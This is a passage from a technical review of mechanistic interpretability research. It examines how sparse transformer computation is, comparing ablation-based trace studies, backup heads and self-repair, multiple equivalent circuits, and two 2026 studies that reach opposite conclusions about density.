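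This is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because part of the difference between selected and random traces could come from the mix of edge types. In the earlier 100-token illustration, a trace with 0.1% of all edges contained nearly a third of the MLP edges. Zeroing a third of the MLP computation would damage most predictions, whichever third the ranking had picked. A random trace of the same size may contain far fewer MLP edges, so random traces with the same number of edges of each type would be a better comparison.

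A trace can also pass both tests even if some of its edges don't matter. Suppose ten edges are enough for a prediction and the model fails without them. If a researcher adds 990 edges that do nothing, the trace of 1,000 is still enough, and removing it still ruins the prediction. To estimate density, researchers need to know that a much smaller trace wouldn't be enough, and neither test measures that.

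A circuit can also be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports both properties for small circuits of MLP neurons on 16 prompts written like simple children's stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits gave the target token at least 95% of its original probability. Removing the same neurons cut the token's probability to a fifth or less of its original value for only 11 prompts. For some of the others, the token kept much of its probability, which suggests that the model had another way to predict it. By comparison, removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

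### Redundancy and self-repair

Two kinds of backup can make a sufficient trace differ from the computation the model uses. In the first, parts do overlapping work at the same time, as in the earlier examples of layers and edges. If either of two heads could make "Paris" the most likely token on its own, a trace with only one of them is sufficient, even though the intact model uses both. Searching for the smallest sufficient trace would therefore underestimate how much computation the model uses.

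In the second kind, a part becomes active only when another fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have explained the effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing heads from GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where three heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

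In the intact model, a completely dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues prove that no score, including those based on vector size, can distinguish the two if it uses only a part's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method measures the effect of removing each head in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a backup head above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

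They also used a stricter control than a random set. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 most similar to the real set in depth and in how much removing them changed the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the effect depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

Normalisation, like backup heads, can compensate for a removed component. It rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution enlarges the others. Suppose two perpendicular contributions have lengths 6 and 8. Their sum has length 10, so scaling it to length 1 reduces them to 0.6 and 0.8. If each raises the same token's score by its scaled length, together they add 1.4. When the first is removed, the second is scaled to 1, so the score falls by 0.4. It would have fallen by 0.6 if the scale had stayed fixed, so normalisation offsets a third of the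 loss.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect on the tokens to which each head contributed most. When a head was removed, normalisation made up for around 30% of its direct contribution to the output, averaged across many layers. Rescaling will also occur when a researcher zeroes most of a graph, but the 30% figure may not apply there because it comes from removing single heads.

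A sufficient trace may reproduce the prediction in a different way from the full model, because the remaining blocks can compensate for the missing edges. Kervadec and colleagues choose the trace's edges from an ordinary run, then rerun the model without the others. The blocks in the trace then receive different inputs and can produce different outputs, so an edge may carry a different vector in the test than it did in the full model.

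Kervadec and colleagues' later study provides some evidence on this. They compared internal representations for 1,000 inputs to OLMo2-7B using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs with similar vectors in one version of the model also have similar vectors in another. As the share of edges kept rose from 0.01% to 1%, the representations in their traces gradually approached those of the full model. With random traces, the representations fell into two separate groups, with an abrupt change at 1%.

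The gradual approach suggests that the larger traces process the text in roughly the normal way. But CKA compares only the pattern of similarities between inputs. Rotating all the vectors in one version would leave the score unchanged, even though later layers would then get quite different information from them. The check also covers only one of the ten models.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

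If a model has more than one route to an answer, a search may find any of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how common this is in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 possible interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

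When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid combinations of circuit and interpretation rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

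Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models. One of their results gives some reason to expect less ambiguity in larger systems. When they trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, at least up to four, and a language model has to learn far more than four.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found several circuits for one behaviour in real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D" and later "A B C". They drew the tokens from different frequency ranges and searched for a circuit three times in each range. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and also between repeated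 searches within the same range.

The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many equivalent subgraphs, and that two circuits with different structures can work the same way.

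This ambiguity matters less for estimating density than for explaining a model. If a prediction has a thousand sufficient traces, each with about 1% of the edges, the estimate is about 1% whichever one the search finds. Claims about what a trace contains, such as how much of it comes from early layers, are less reliable, because an equally good trace might have a different composition.

### How stable the scores are

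A circuit's score can also change with details of the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the size of the units, the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two had made the same six choices. When they varied the choices for known circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed considerably, so they conclude that a score reflects the method as well as the circuit.

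Many researchers select individual edges but then test the circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of every component in it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Kervadec and colleagues avoid the problem because they remove every edge outside the trace.

A circuit's score also varies with the sample of test inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how far apart two scores for the same circuit can be for this reason alone, and in one case the figure was about 122 percentage points. The scores are normalised so that an empty circuit gets 0% and the full model 100%, and in that case the empty circuit and the full model had almost the same raw score. If the full model's raw score is 10.0 and an empty circuit's is 9.9, a random change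 of 0.1 in a circuit's raw score moves its normalised score by 100 points. The total variation distance needs no such normalisation, which is another advantage of comparing whole predictions.

Researchers seldom report this kind of uncertainty, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which treats a circuit as a statistical estimate that depends on the inputs and settings as well as on the model. But *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does test how much its results depend on the intervention, by measuring the effects of fixed sets of attention heads under removal and under patching in two directions. A similar test for density would keep the traces fixed and compare their errors under zero, mean and optimal ablation.

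## Two studies of whole predictions and why they disagree

In both 2026 studies, Kervadec and colleagues rank the edges of the token-wise graph by size, keep the highest-ranked ones, zero the rest and compare the output with the full model's. In January they concluded that models generally need a large part of the graph. In May they reported that about a thousandth of it is enough to reproduce the full model's most likely next token. Both studies include OLMo2-7B, so the difference in results must come from how they did the experiments.

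### January 2026: a straight line

In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues studied 13 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They gave the models 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia articles, averaging about 20 words each. For each fragment, they measured the total variation distance for traces at 15 thresholds.

In all the models, the error fell roughly linearly as the traces grew. If it fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, a model with half its edges would still have an error of 0.5, and no small group of edges would account for most of the drop in error.

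At a threshold of 0.1%, the traces for OLMo2-7B contained 30% of all edges on average, and they matched the full model's nucleus only up to between 0 and 20% of the probability. Kervadec and colleagues say this is enough to produce at least the most likely token, but a range that starts at zero suggests that some of these traces got even that token wrong.

The density index varied widely between predictions. Most predictions were near the middle of the scale, but one had an index of 0.8. It followed a fragment about the history of mathematics in economics that breaks off after the word "Then". For that prediction, the error in OLMo2-7B became small only with almost the full graph.

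Kervadec and colleagues concluded that processing is generally dense, and that this calls into question the assumption behind the search for small circuits. They also suggested that the density might reflect redundancy, with many pathways able to produce the same prediction. But if each pathway could produce the prediction alone, the model would look sparse. It would look dense if the prediction needed all the pathways to reach full strength, for example if each of ten supplied a tenth of the total.

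### May 2026: a steep drop and a long tail

In the later study, the same team used ten models with 7 to 14.8 billion parameters and inputs of about 40 words, and fixed 26 trace sizes in advance. This time the error fell in two phases rather than in a straight line. It dropped steeply between about 0.01% and 1% of the edges, then declined slowly until the graph was complete. The team call these the construction phase and the refinement phase. When they used a formal criterion to locate the construction phase in each model, it ran from 0.02% to 1.7% of the edges on average.

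A trace of about 0.1% of the edges, called the minimal core, was typically enough to recover the most likely token. Traces of about 1% of the edges recovered the nucleus covering 40 to 60% of the probability. The table below converts these percentages into numbers of edges for the earlier example of a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, given an input of 50 tokens (about 40 words).

| Share of the graph | Number of edges | What the May study reports at this size |
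|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 127 | The error begins to drop steeply |
| 0.1% | 1,271 | The most likely token is typically correct |
| 1% | 12,711 | The nucleus is correct for 40 to 60% of the probability |
| 100% | 1,271,053 | The full prediction |

The start of the construction phase may partly reflect the model's depth, because a single path from input to output already uses 64 of the 127 edges in the smallest of these traces.

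Programs that generate text often use nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the nucleus, and the team describes 60% as a typical setting for good text. For many predictions, then, a trace of about 1% would give the program nearly the right set of tokens to draw from. It might still give those tokens the wrong relative probabilities, which nucleus reconstruction doesn't measure.

### What the minimal core contains

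In traces smaller than 0.01%, almost all the edges come from the final layers, where the search starts. But at 0.1%, the initial and early-middle layers of Qwen3-14B-Base supply 80% of the edges. As the traces grow further, the share from later layers rises again, and so does the share of attention edges. The team conclude that an early-layer core makes a rough prediction, which later layers and attention refine.

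Part of this later change follows from the edge counts. The 50-token graph has only 4,653 residual and MLP edges, or 0.37% of the total. Even if a trace with 1% of the graph's edges included all of them, its other 8,058 edges, or 63%, would have to be attention edges. In a 10% trace, at least 96% would be attention edges. The share of attention edges would therefore increase during refinement even if those edges contributed nothing to the refinement. The late layers' share must also rise, since the full graph has nearly the same number of edges in every layer. Researchers could test which additions reduce the error by adding only late-layer edges to the core in one test and only early-layer edges in another.

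The core is fairly stable across inputs. The average Jaccard overlap between cores, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number found in either, is about 0.5. At that overlap, two cores of 300 parts each share 200. The team also grouped the edges by component, such as a particular head or a layer's MLP block. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 20% of components that appeared most often supplied 80% of the core's edges across all inputs.

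This concentration comes partly from the residual and MLP edges. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads has 1,600 heads but only 80 residual and MLP components, counting one of each per layer. Those 80 are about 5% of the components, yet their edges make up half of the core. If all 80 are among the most frequent 20% of components, the other 256 in that group are heads. These are 16% of all heads and supply 60% of the core's attention edges. So the attention edges are concentrated in certain heads, but less strongly than the figures of 20% and 80% suggest.

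### Possible causes of the reversal

The May study does not cite the January paper, and its discussion section does not explain why the result changed, so any explanation has to come from comparing the two designs.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14.8 billion parameters |
| Inputs | 5,000, about 20 words each | 4,275 to 5,000 valid ones per model, about 40 words each |
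| Score, as printed | Size of the edge's vector | Size as a share of all vectors entering the node |
| Trace sizes | Whatever 15 thresholds produced | 26 fixed sizes, 17 of them at or below 1% |
| Replacement for removed edges | Zero | Zero |
| Software | Hooks attached to existing models | Modified source code of the models |
| Edges needed for the most likely token | About 30% in OLMo2-7B | About 0.1% |
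| Conclusion | Generally dense | Sparse core, denser refinement |

The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies tested OLMo2-7B and each found nearly the same curve in all its models.

Doubling the input length makes an unchanged computation look about four times sparser, but the two studies' figures differ by a factor of 300. In the example model, 30% of the graph for 25 tokens is about 98,000 edges, while 0.1% of the graph for 50 tokens is 1,271. By this count, the May traces recovered the most likely token with about 1/77 as many edges, even though the text was twice as long.

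The scale of the axis affects a curve's shape and area, but not the error at a given size. An error that fell linearly from 1 to 0 as edges were added would be 0.99 with 1% of the edges and 0.9 with 10%. On a logarithmic axis, that curve would stay almost flat across most of the plot and drop steeply at the right-hand end, whereas the May curve drops in the middle.

One study emphasises total variation and the other the nucleus, but this difference also doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Suppose that the nucleus for 40% of the probability contains a single token, and that the trace recovers it. The full model and the trace then both give that token a probability of at least 0.4, so their distributions overlap by at least 0.4 and the total variation distance is at most 0.6. The straight line implies an error of 0.99 for a trace with 1% of the edges, and a trace with that error can't recover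 this nucleus.

The grid of sizes is a more plausible cause at first sight. If the January traces had jumped from 0.1% of the graph to 30%, a straight line between those two points would have hidden a steep drop. Averaging could also have hidden one, because the same threshold produces traces of different sizes for different inputs. If 30% of the traces at some threshold contained nearly the whole graph and the rest contained almost nothing, the average size would be about 30%, although no trace was near that size.

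Neither effect explains the results for OLMo2-7B. The average trace at 30% was poor, so a gap below 30% can't be the reason. The mixture just described would give an average recovery close to 30%, because the nearly complete traces would recover most of the probability, but Kervadec and colleagues report at most 20%.

### Scoring or software

The score would explain the reversal well if the January study used its published formula. Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly from layer to layer, and that the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks also grow, but more slowly. A threshold on raw size would therefore tend to keep late edges and drop early ones, which can disconnect a trace from the input text. The error would stay high until the threshold was low enough to include most of the graph.

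But the thresholds in the January study are so low that they make more sense for shares than for raw sizes. If the scores were shares, both studies added edges in the same order, apart from ties. A trace with 30% of the edges would then contain the 1% trace for the same input. Yet the 1% traces in the May study recovered 40 to 60% of the probability, while the 30% traces in the January study recovered at most 20%. Adding edges doesn't always reduce the error, but such a large loss would be strange because the error in the May study declines as traces grow.

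A threshold of 0.1% on shares would also leave out very few large individual contributions. It would keep every MLP edge that supplied at least 0.1% of a node the search had reached. The missing 70% of the graph would be almost entirely attention edges, each supplying less than that. The May traces left out far more of these tiny contributions and did better, although hundreds of them can add up.

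The other main possible explanation is the software. Kervadec and colleagues say the January study used hooks, which are functions that a researcher attaches to parts of a running model to read or change their values. In May, the team instead rewrote the models' source code. Attention edges are awkward to handle with hooks because a standard attention block returns only the sum over all its heads and source tokens, so the researcher has to reconstruct each term and remove it separately. A mistake in this step could make a trace fail until nearly all its edges were present. The January comparison with random traces doesn't rule out such a mistake, because it could have affected those traces too.

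Neither paper identifies such a mistake, and the score may have been raw after all. The papers show that the same team got very different results for the same model with two closely related procedures. Attributing the gap to the score or the software is an inference, though the other differences seem too small to explain it. Running both programs on the same 20-word inputs to OLMo2-7B, with traces of the same sizes, could settle the question. The cause would be the score if the programs chose different edges, or the ablation if they chose the same edges but measured different errors.

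### Why "dense" is easier to overturn than "sparse"

The May result deserves more weight for a reason that doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Let $E$ be the set of all edges, $P$ the full model's prediction and $P_T$ the prediction from a trace $T$. The quantity of interest is the smallest share of edges that keeps the error within some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$s^*(\varepsilon) = \min_{T \subseteq E}\left\{\frac{|T|}{|E|} \;:\; \delta_{TV}(P_T, P) \le \varepsilon\right\}.$$

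Any trace that meets the tolerance gives an upper bound on $s^*$, however the researcher found it, but a trace that fails doesn't show that other traces would fail too. To show that a prediction needs more than 1% of the edges, a researcher would have to rule out every subgraph with 1% of the edges or fewer. In the example model's 25-token graph, the number of sets with exactly 1% of the edges has about 7,900 digits. The January study tested at most 15 traces per input.

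A better ranking can therefore disprove a claim of density. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledged this in January, when they listed as a limitation that better methods could lead to lower density. Their January and May data can both be correct if the January ranking missed the small traces. But if the May data are correct, the most likely token does not generally require a large part of the graph.

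A claim of sparsity can also be wrong, but for different reasons. The upper bound assumes that the software completely removes the edges outside the trace. If some of their information leaked through, almost any trace would have a low error. In the May study, random traces had larger errors than the selected ones at every trace size, which is evidence against such a leak. A search through enormous numbers of traces for one with a low error might also find one that reproduces the output by accident. The team avoided this problem by choosing edges only by their size, without looking at the error.

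The May study's evidence about the refinement phase is limited for the same reason. The error declined slowly beyond 1% of the edges, which the team describe as denser computation. But this again shows only that the procedure failed to find small traces, this time for most of the probability distribution instead of its most likely token. A better ranking, or a milder replacement than zero, might shorten the refinement phase, just as the May procedure lowered the January estimates. The evidence for a sparse core is therefore stronger than the evidence for dense refinement.

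### Whether the search favours early layers

The search can also affect where the core appears to be. The May scores are shares, so an edge of a given size scores lower in later layers, where the residual stream is larger.

Suppose that the initial vector has length 1 and every block adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to everything before it. After $k-1$ blocks the stream has length $\sqrt{k}$, so block $k$ has a score of

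$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{k}} .$$

The fourth block gets 33% and the 64th gets 11%. All the blocks contribute equally to the final vector, but the search would tend to add the early ones first. It would pass through the late layers mainly along the residual edges, which have high scores there.

Real models have a similar imbalance. Csordás and colleagues divided the size of each block's output by the size of the stream it enters. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio drops sharply around the middle of the model, especially for attention, and recovers only in the last few layers. They point out that the blocks' outputs have the same expected size before training, so later layers, which add to a larger stream, start out with a lower ratio. Training could make up for this by increasing the weights in later layers, but most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights.

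A late layer with a small share may still be important to the prediction. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B and found that late layers were about as important for the current prediction as early ones. They used ten grade-school mathematics problems and recorded the largest change in the output, so the result may not hold for the average token of ordinary text.

This imbalance is probably weaker in Qwen3-14B, where the ratio is steadier in later layers than it is in the Llama models. But the core of Qwen3-14B-Base is also 80% early, so the scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

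The backward search has another bias, toward lower layers, whatever score it uses. When it follows an attention edge from layer 20 to another token, it can continue only through that token's vectors in layers 1 to 19. Suppose the search follows the final token through 32 layers, branches to one new token in every fourth layer, and follows each of those down to the input. About 69% of the residual edges in this trace would be in the lower half of the model, even though the search treated all layers alike. A fairer test would compare the core's layers with those in random traces of the same size, which have the same branching structure.

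Neither bias affects the finding that the core is sufficient, since the most likely token usually stayed the same when the team removed everything else. But the biases weaken the claim that early layers make the prediction, because another trace of similar size with more edges from late layers might also work.

Evidence from another method, the logit lens, partly supports the two phases. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. Csordás and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 70B and found that the predictions begin to approach the final one around the middle of the model. The result fits late refinement and doesn't depend on the size of any edge.

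It fits less well with an early core that already contains a rough prediction. If the final top tokens become readable only in the second half of the model, the early layers may have gathered the necessary information without yet turning it into a prediction. The 20% of the core's edges that come from later layers, about 250 edges in the 50-token example, could then be essential for forming the prediction.

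### Findings common to both studies

The two studies reached different conclusions, but both found that the most likely token returns well before the rest of the distribution. In January, Kervadec and colleagues warned that heavy pruning often preserves only this token and flattens the other probabilities. In both papers, they recommend testing circuits against the whole output distribution and studying dense processing with graph-theory tools, instead of looking only for very small circuits.

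In both studies, density also varied considerably from one input to another, and inputs that needed more edges in one model tended to need more in others. The ranking of inputs may therefore be more reliable than the absolute level of density, which changed greatly between January and May. But one team did both studies with related methods, so their agreement is not an independent replication. Both cover only English text, and the ten models in the May study are all dense transformers of moderate size. The results may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, which skip most of their MLP weights even with no edges removed.

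The May study proposes the minimal core as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit that can faithfully represent a model's processing. A fixed percentage is a poor guide for the short prompts that circuit researchers often use. For a 15-token sentence like the one about Mary and John, 0.1% of the graph in the example model is 121 edges, and a single path from the input to the output uses more than half of them.

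## Which tokens need more computation

Kervadec and colleagues measured how far models agree on which inputs are dense. They computed the density index, the area under the error curve, for the same text fragments in all 13 models of the January study, then calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair of models. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across pairs. In May, they found correlations from 0.26 to 0.71, with an average of 0.52.

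A correlation of 0.5 is moderate. If densities are normally distributed, as they roughly were in January, two models with this correlation agree on which of two random inputs is denser about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the lowest and highest correlations in May, they would agree 59% and 76% of the time.

Kervadec and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that density depends mainly on the input and much less on the model. If each model's density is the sum of a part that all models share and an unrelated part of its own, a correlation of 0.5 means that the shared part accounts for about half of the variation. The other half includes measurement noise as well as real differences between models.

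Some of the shared half may come from text length, since longer fragments have larger graphs in every model. Comparing only inputs with the same number of tokens would remove this effect.

### Uncertainty and word frequency

In both studies, the team tested whether density rises with a model's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the output distribution,

$$H(P) = -\sum_v P(v)\,\ln P(v),$$

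which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. If five tokens have 0.2 each, it is 1.61.

| Density compared with | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Density in another model | Average 0.48 | 0.26 to 0.71, average 0.52 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.06 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.37, average 0.22 |
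| Frequency of the most likely token | No correlation reported | −0.45 to −0.22 |

The January figures for entropy are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Squaring one gives the share of variation the line accounts for, so entropy accounted for less than 8% of the variation in density in every model. May's average of 0.22 is a Spearman correlation and corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ranks. Someone who knew only which of two inputs had the higher entropy could guess the denser one correctly about 57% of the time.

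All the May correlations are statistically significant, but with almost 5,000 inputs per model, even a correlation of 0.04 is significant. A correlation that small is probably not due to chance, but it is almost useless for predicting density.

The link with frequency is somewhat stronger. For each input, Kervadec and colleagues looked up how often the model's most likely next token occurs in Wikipedia text. In every model, density tended to be lower when that token was common, and frequency accounted for 5 to 20% of the variation in ranks. They infer that small traces can encode shallow statistics such as how common a token is, while predicting rare tokens takes larger traces.

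### Density in generated text

A fragment gives only one prediction, at its end. In a second January experiment, Kervadec and colleagues measured density word by word in text that the models generated. They took 660 prompts from fiction, news and Wikipedia, balanced by the part of speech of the last word. Five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, continued the prompts for 30 tokens. For a word made of several tokens, the researchers used the highest density among those tokens.

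The team then trained a gradient-boosted regression to predict a word's density from its frequency and its position in the text. This kind of regression adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The team separated the influence of frequency from that of position using SHAP values, which divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features. For example, if the baseline density is 0.50 and the regression predicts 0.56 for a rare word late in the text, the SHAP values might be +0.08 for frequency and −0.02 for position.

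Density was higher for rarer words in all five models. It fell as the context grew in three models and changed little with position in the other two. In every model, density was higher for the first words after the prompt. Kervadec and colleagues speculate that the prompt may be harder to process than the model's own output because a person wrote it.

SHAP values describe the regression, so they are informative about density only to the extent that the regression fits well, and the team do not report its fit. Using the highest density in each word may also exaggerate the effect of frequency, because rare words are more often split into several tokens and the maximum of several values tends to be higher than a single value. If token densities were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for a two-token word and 0.85 for a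 three-token word. Rare words would then look denser even if frequency had no effect on the density of any token. The May correlations avoid this problem because they use single tokens.

The graph grows as the text goes on, which could explain part of the effect of position. But it grows in all five models, and only three show a clear trend, so something else must differ between those three and the other two.

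### How uncertainty can raise the index by itself

It is tempting to conclude from these results that models do more computation for harder inputs. For entropy, the error measure could produce the same correlation. Suppose a trace gives all its probability to the full model's most likely token. Its total variation distance is then

$$\delta_{TV} = 1 - P(\text{top token}).$$

The error is 0.05 if the full model gives that token a probability of 95%, but 0.8 if five tokens share the probability equally. Suppose also that both predictions need half the edges, and that every smaller trace finds only the top token. On a linear axis, the density index is $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ for the first prediction and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for the second, a sixteenfold difference even though both need the same share of the graph.

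Kervadec and colleagues reported in May that minimal traces reproduce low-entropy predictions almost perfectly, while high-entropy predictions go through a longer refinement phase. We would expect this pattern from the error measure alone. The densest January example, which breaks off after "Then", also has many possible continuations.

The bias can also run the other way. If a trace spreads its probability equally over ten tokens, including the right ones, its error is 0.5 for the five-way tie but 0.85 for the confident prediction. Small traces may well spread probability this way, since heavy pruning flattened the distribution below the top token in the January study.

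The correlations between density and entropy are too small for entropy to be the main reason why models agree on which inputs are dense. If density has a correlation of 0.22 with entropy in each of two models, and the models have identical entropies, a linear effect of entropy would produce a correlation of only $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$ between their densities. Even with May's highest figure of 0.37, it would be 0.14, far less than the average agreement of 0.52. The link between density and entropy is also so weak that the error measure could account for all of it. The measure's bias could still be large, because biases in opposite directions could partly cancel.

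The best control would compare inputs whose output distributions have the same shape. Suppose that for two inputs the full model's probabilities, in descending order, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A trace that finds only the top token has an error of 0.4 for both. If one input still has a higher index, the difference can't come from how spread out its probabilities are. Researchers could use such pairs to test the effects of frequency, position or grammar. Entropy would be the same for both inputs in a pair, so testing its effect would require a measure of computation that doesn't compare outputs.

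### Neuron counts by token and position

One way to estimate the computation a token uses is to count the neurons with nonzero activations. Cetin and colleagues did this for about a million tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained with a penalty on activity. Among common tokens, the lowest counts were for pieces of web links, such as "doi" and "gov", and the first parts of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". What follows these tokens is usually easy to predict. The highest counts were for words that are informative about a passage's content, such as "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde".

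These results fit the idea that predictable text takes less computation, and the entropy bias can't affect them. But they measure something slightly different from the density studies, because Cetin and colleagues grouped the counts by the token the model was reading, whereas Kervadec and colleagues looked at the frequency of the token it was about to produce. A high count for "Vermont" may come from representing Vermont for use much later in the text rather than from difficulty predicting the next word. The examples are also the extremes of a long list.

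Neuron counts were far higher for the first tokens of a sequence and then fell steeply. A growing denominator can't explain the fall, because every token has the same number of neurons available. The fall is better evidence for an effect of context than the January regression, although it is steepest at positions before most of the January prompts ended. The activity penalty may also contribute to the fall, because it trains a model to use fewer neurons wherever possible, and ordinary models are trained without it.

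### Whether harder tokens need more layers

Extra computation could also take the form of more layers used before a model settles on an answer. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use deeper layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reached the same conclusion for 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family and its derivatives, comparing everyday sentence completion, grade-school mathematics and competition mathematics. One of its measures finds the layer where the model switches from mostly erasing information in the residual stream to strengthening what is there. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the switch came at layer 43 for sentence completion and layer 46 for both kinds of mathematics.

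Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, a measure based on the logit lens gave an effective depth of layer 20 for sentence completion, layer 1 for grade-school mathematics and layer 24 for competition mathematics.

Both teams averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which could hide a real effect. *What Does a Token Cost?* found that a very small model can predict most tokens in a worked solution. If 5% of the tokens needed ten extra layers, the average would rise by only half a layer.

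*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions with one-token answers. Each question is a short story about a family, ending with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model must work out the relationship from a chain of 2 to 10 facts. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did badly on the task.

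The contrast became clearer when Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories, but the models lost their general language ability. When the researchers retrained only the attention blocks with small adjustments, the models kept that ability, and the right answer appeared at similar depths for all chain lengths. They suggest that the need to handle ordinary language limits which layers can be used for harder reasoning.

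The evidence is stronger for ordinary words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reads out intermediate predictions with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. In multi-token answers, earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New" does for "York". For facts with three-token answers, Pythia's first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

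However, early layers tend to predict common words by default. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. If a model's default guess is "the", then "the" will rank first early whenever it is the right answer, even if the model needs many more layers to rule out the alternatives. Gupta and colleagues got a similar result when they recorded the last time a word crossed a given rank instead of the first, so it is less likely that default guesses that happened to be right explain the whole difference.

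The same head start could help explain why density is lower for frequent tokens. A small trace that outputs common words regardless of the input will have a low error whenever the full model also predicts a common word. The low density is correct in the sense that the trace is sufficient for that prediction, but the full model may have used much more of the graph to determine that the common word was right.

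A token can be hard to predict because many continuations are plausible or because the right one takes work to find. After "Her name was", a model should be uncertain because many names are possible, and more computation wouldn't narrow them down. After "17 × 23 =", there is only one right answer, but the model has to work it out. Entropy is high in the first case and, in a model that can multiply, low in the second. Density could therefore correlate weakly with entropy and still be much more strongly linked to the amount of reasoning, but neither study by Kervadec and colleagues measures reasoning directly.

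### Density as a measure of linguistic complexity

In both papers, the team proposes that density could be a new measure of linguistic complexity. They argue that language models use fewer resources for less demanding input, such as frequent words, and compare this to the growing consensus that people process language efficiently. Such a measure would be useful to linguists because they could apply it to any sentence without first agreeing on a theory of grammar.

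If density measures complexity, it should respond to structure even when simpler properties stay the same. "The reporter who attacked the senator admitted the error" and "The reporter who the senator attacked admitted the error" contain the same words in a different order, but people usually find the second sentence harder to understand. Density should therefore be higher for the second sentence in most models, even when researchers compare only positions where the output distributions have similar shapes.

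Density would also have to provide information that linguists' existing measures do not. Linguists often use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the next word, to predict how long people take to read that word. Surprisal requires one ordinary forward pass, whereas density requires rerunning the model with traces of many sizes. Density would justify the extra computation if it improved predictions of reading times after researchers had accounted for surprisal, word frequency and word length.

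The main experiments also measure only one prediction per fragment, which isn't enough to score a whole sentence. The next word can be obvious after a long, complicated fragment and hard to predict after a simple one that ends at "Then". To give a sentence a single score, researchers would have to measure density at every word and decide whether to use the average, the total or the peak.

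## Why circuits for single tasks are so small

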